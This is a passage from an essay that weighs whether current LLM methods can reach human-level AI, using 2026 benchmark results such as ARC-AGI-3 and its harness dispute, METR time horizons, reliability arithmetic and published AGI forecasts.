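- Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers avoids both limits, because a program does the checking.

Developers overcame the first two limits within a few years while keeping the same basic network. Demski expects more changes of this kind. Someone watching the debate objected that LLMs probably have other weaknesses nobody has named yet. Demski answered that researchers can keep trying after each failure, and that LLMs need not overcome every weakness if they become good enough to speed up AI research. His second point is weaker, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were worst at choosing and abandoning research directions.

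Demski also doubts that the need for huge amounts of data is fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and transformers have reached the level of GPT-2 this way. This shows that transformers can narrow the gap with people in how much they learn from the same amount of language, but GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, so the result doesn't show that they can match people.

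Some specific predictions about LLMs have failed. In 2022 LeCun said even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because he believed no text explained this. GPT-4 got the example right within a year. This one example doesn't refute his whole theory, but text evidently contains more about the physical world than he supposed.

Harder tests followed. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and in 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 70%, roughly the level of people with PhDs in the subject. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

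Demski had complained that when he asked LLMs to prove new theorems, their proofs usually contained a hidden, basic logical error. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If so, LLMs are no longer "poor at novel tasks" in mathematics. The critics could still be right about other subjects, because proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

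LLM progress had not obviously stalled by late 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The highest score in late September was 58. But much of the progress has come from rapid growth in training computation, and companies probably can't afford to keep that growth going much beyond 2030. If LLMs haven't reached human-level AI by then, their progress is likely to slow.

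### ARC-AGI and the test of novelty

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to measuring what Marcus and Tsvi say is missing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, designs problems that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two editions, the test-taker sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, LLMs without reasoning training scored zero and reasoning models scored in single digits. GPT-5.2 passed 50% that December.

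ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The score also depends on efficiency, measured by comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed it.

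At first, models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had reported in July that these two features tripled Sol's score. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its official setup by arguing that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

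Astra has several settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra's lowest-scoring setting beat its best Standard result by 34 points. Much of its trouble with the Standard harness therefore seems to have come from losing its earlier reasoning rather than being unable to work out the games.

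The Standard figures are the right ones for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure was 62.7%. The 99.9% seems more relevant to whether AI needs a new method, because the adapter is ordinary engineering around the same model. A person who forgot all her thoughts after every move and had only a notebook to rely on would also do badly. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

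Astra also learned efficiently. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months.

Astra's notes and code are relevant to LeCun's demand for world models. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the time, the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. The program is a working model of a small world. It is also symbolic, so a supporter of Marcus could say that Astra and its program together are the mixture of neural and symbolic methods he has long recommended, although the LLM wrote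 the symbolic part itself.

ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. They also don't test Sutton's complaint. Keeping a record of one game helps Astra during that game, but its weights stay the same, so it doesn't become a better player over months of practice.

### What a fallen benchmark shows

How much a result like this should raise p depends on how unlikely the result would be if the current method were insufficient. Suppose someone starts with p at 50% and thinks that, if the current method is sufficient, a test had a 90% chance of being passed by now. If she thinks it had a 60% chance even if the method is insufficient, learning that it was passed raises p to 60%. If she had put that second chance at only 10%, p would rise to 90%.

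ARC-AGI-3 should therefore have changed the minds of people who thought LLMs couldn't handle unfamiliar problems at all. It should matter much less to people who always expected LLMs to master short, closed games and fail at long, open-ended work. Developers can also train models specifically for a well-known test, which makes success on it more likely whichever view is right.

Different tests can also give very different impressions of progress. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists late-November rankings from Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, was tenth overall, and GPT-6 Astra wasn't in the top ten. Opus 4.7 was only 26 points behind the leader, so users would prefer the leader's answer about 54% of the time. The votes measure taste more than ability, but they suggest that a huge gain on one test may be barely noticeable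 in everyday use.

### Long tasks and reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Several estimates from 2026 have the time horizon doubling about every four months.

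METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly in software, where results are often easy to check. The figures are also for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker.

The sceptics' best reply to high scores is that the models are unreliable. Even Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, said in 2023 that if LLMs disappointed economically, the reason would be a lack of reliability. He compared them to his Tesla, which seemed to do everything but was still a long way from dependable.

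A simple model shows how much the required success rate matters. If an AI with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, it can manage tasks of these lengths:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

On this model, unreliability delays LLMs but doesn't stop them. Going from 14-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks at 99% reliability takes about five doublings, or twenty months at the recent pace. Sceptics can reply that failures aren't spread so evenly. If the last few per cent of failures come from situations unlike the training data, as Marcus would expect, each improvement may take much longer than the one before, as it has with self-driving cars.

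PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but it means 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts. A checker that caught and corrected nine in ten failures would leave only four, without any new method. The checker would help much less if it were a similar model that missed the same unusual cases.

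### What current forecasts assume

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are based on different definitions. The first row below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the next two from Metaculus in July 2026.

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's expert panel | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
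| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test, a school maths exam and other set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a harder Turing test, assembles a model car and meets other conditions | October 2032 |
| Demski | General intelligence that rapidly improves itself | About 2029 |

The institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so its chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047, also assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

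Demski largely agrees with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. On the other side, Marcus cites Andrej Karpathy's 2025 estimate that AGI was a decade away, which is still much sooner than "decades".

None of these forecasts gives a value for p. The AAAI survey covered the method but not the date, and the others give dates without separating the routes to AGI. We can only infer p from the dates, using the earlier illustrative chances of AGI within ten years, which were 60% if the current method is sufficient and 14% if it isn't. Metaculus's median of 2032 implies at least a 50% chance within ten years, which requires p to be at least 78%. The institute's panel gives at most about 40% over the same period, so its p can be no higher than 57%.

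If a successor needed no development time, the 14% would rise to 39%, Metaculus's forecast would require a p of only 52%, and the panel's p could be no higher than 5%. Someone who forecasts an early date may therefore be confident in LLMs or may expect a replacement to develop quickly.
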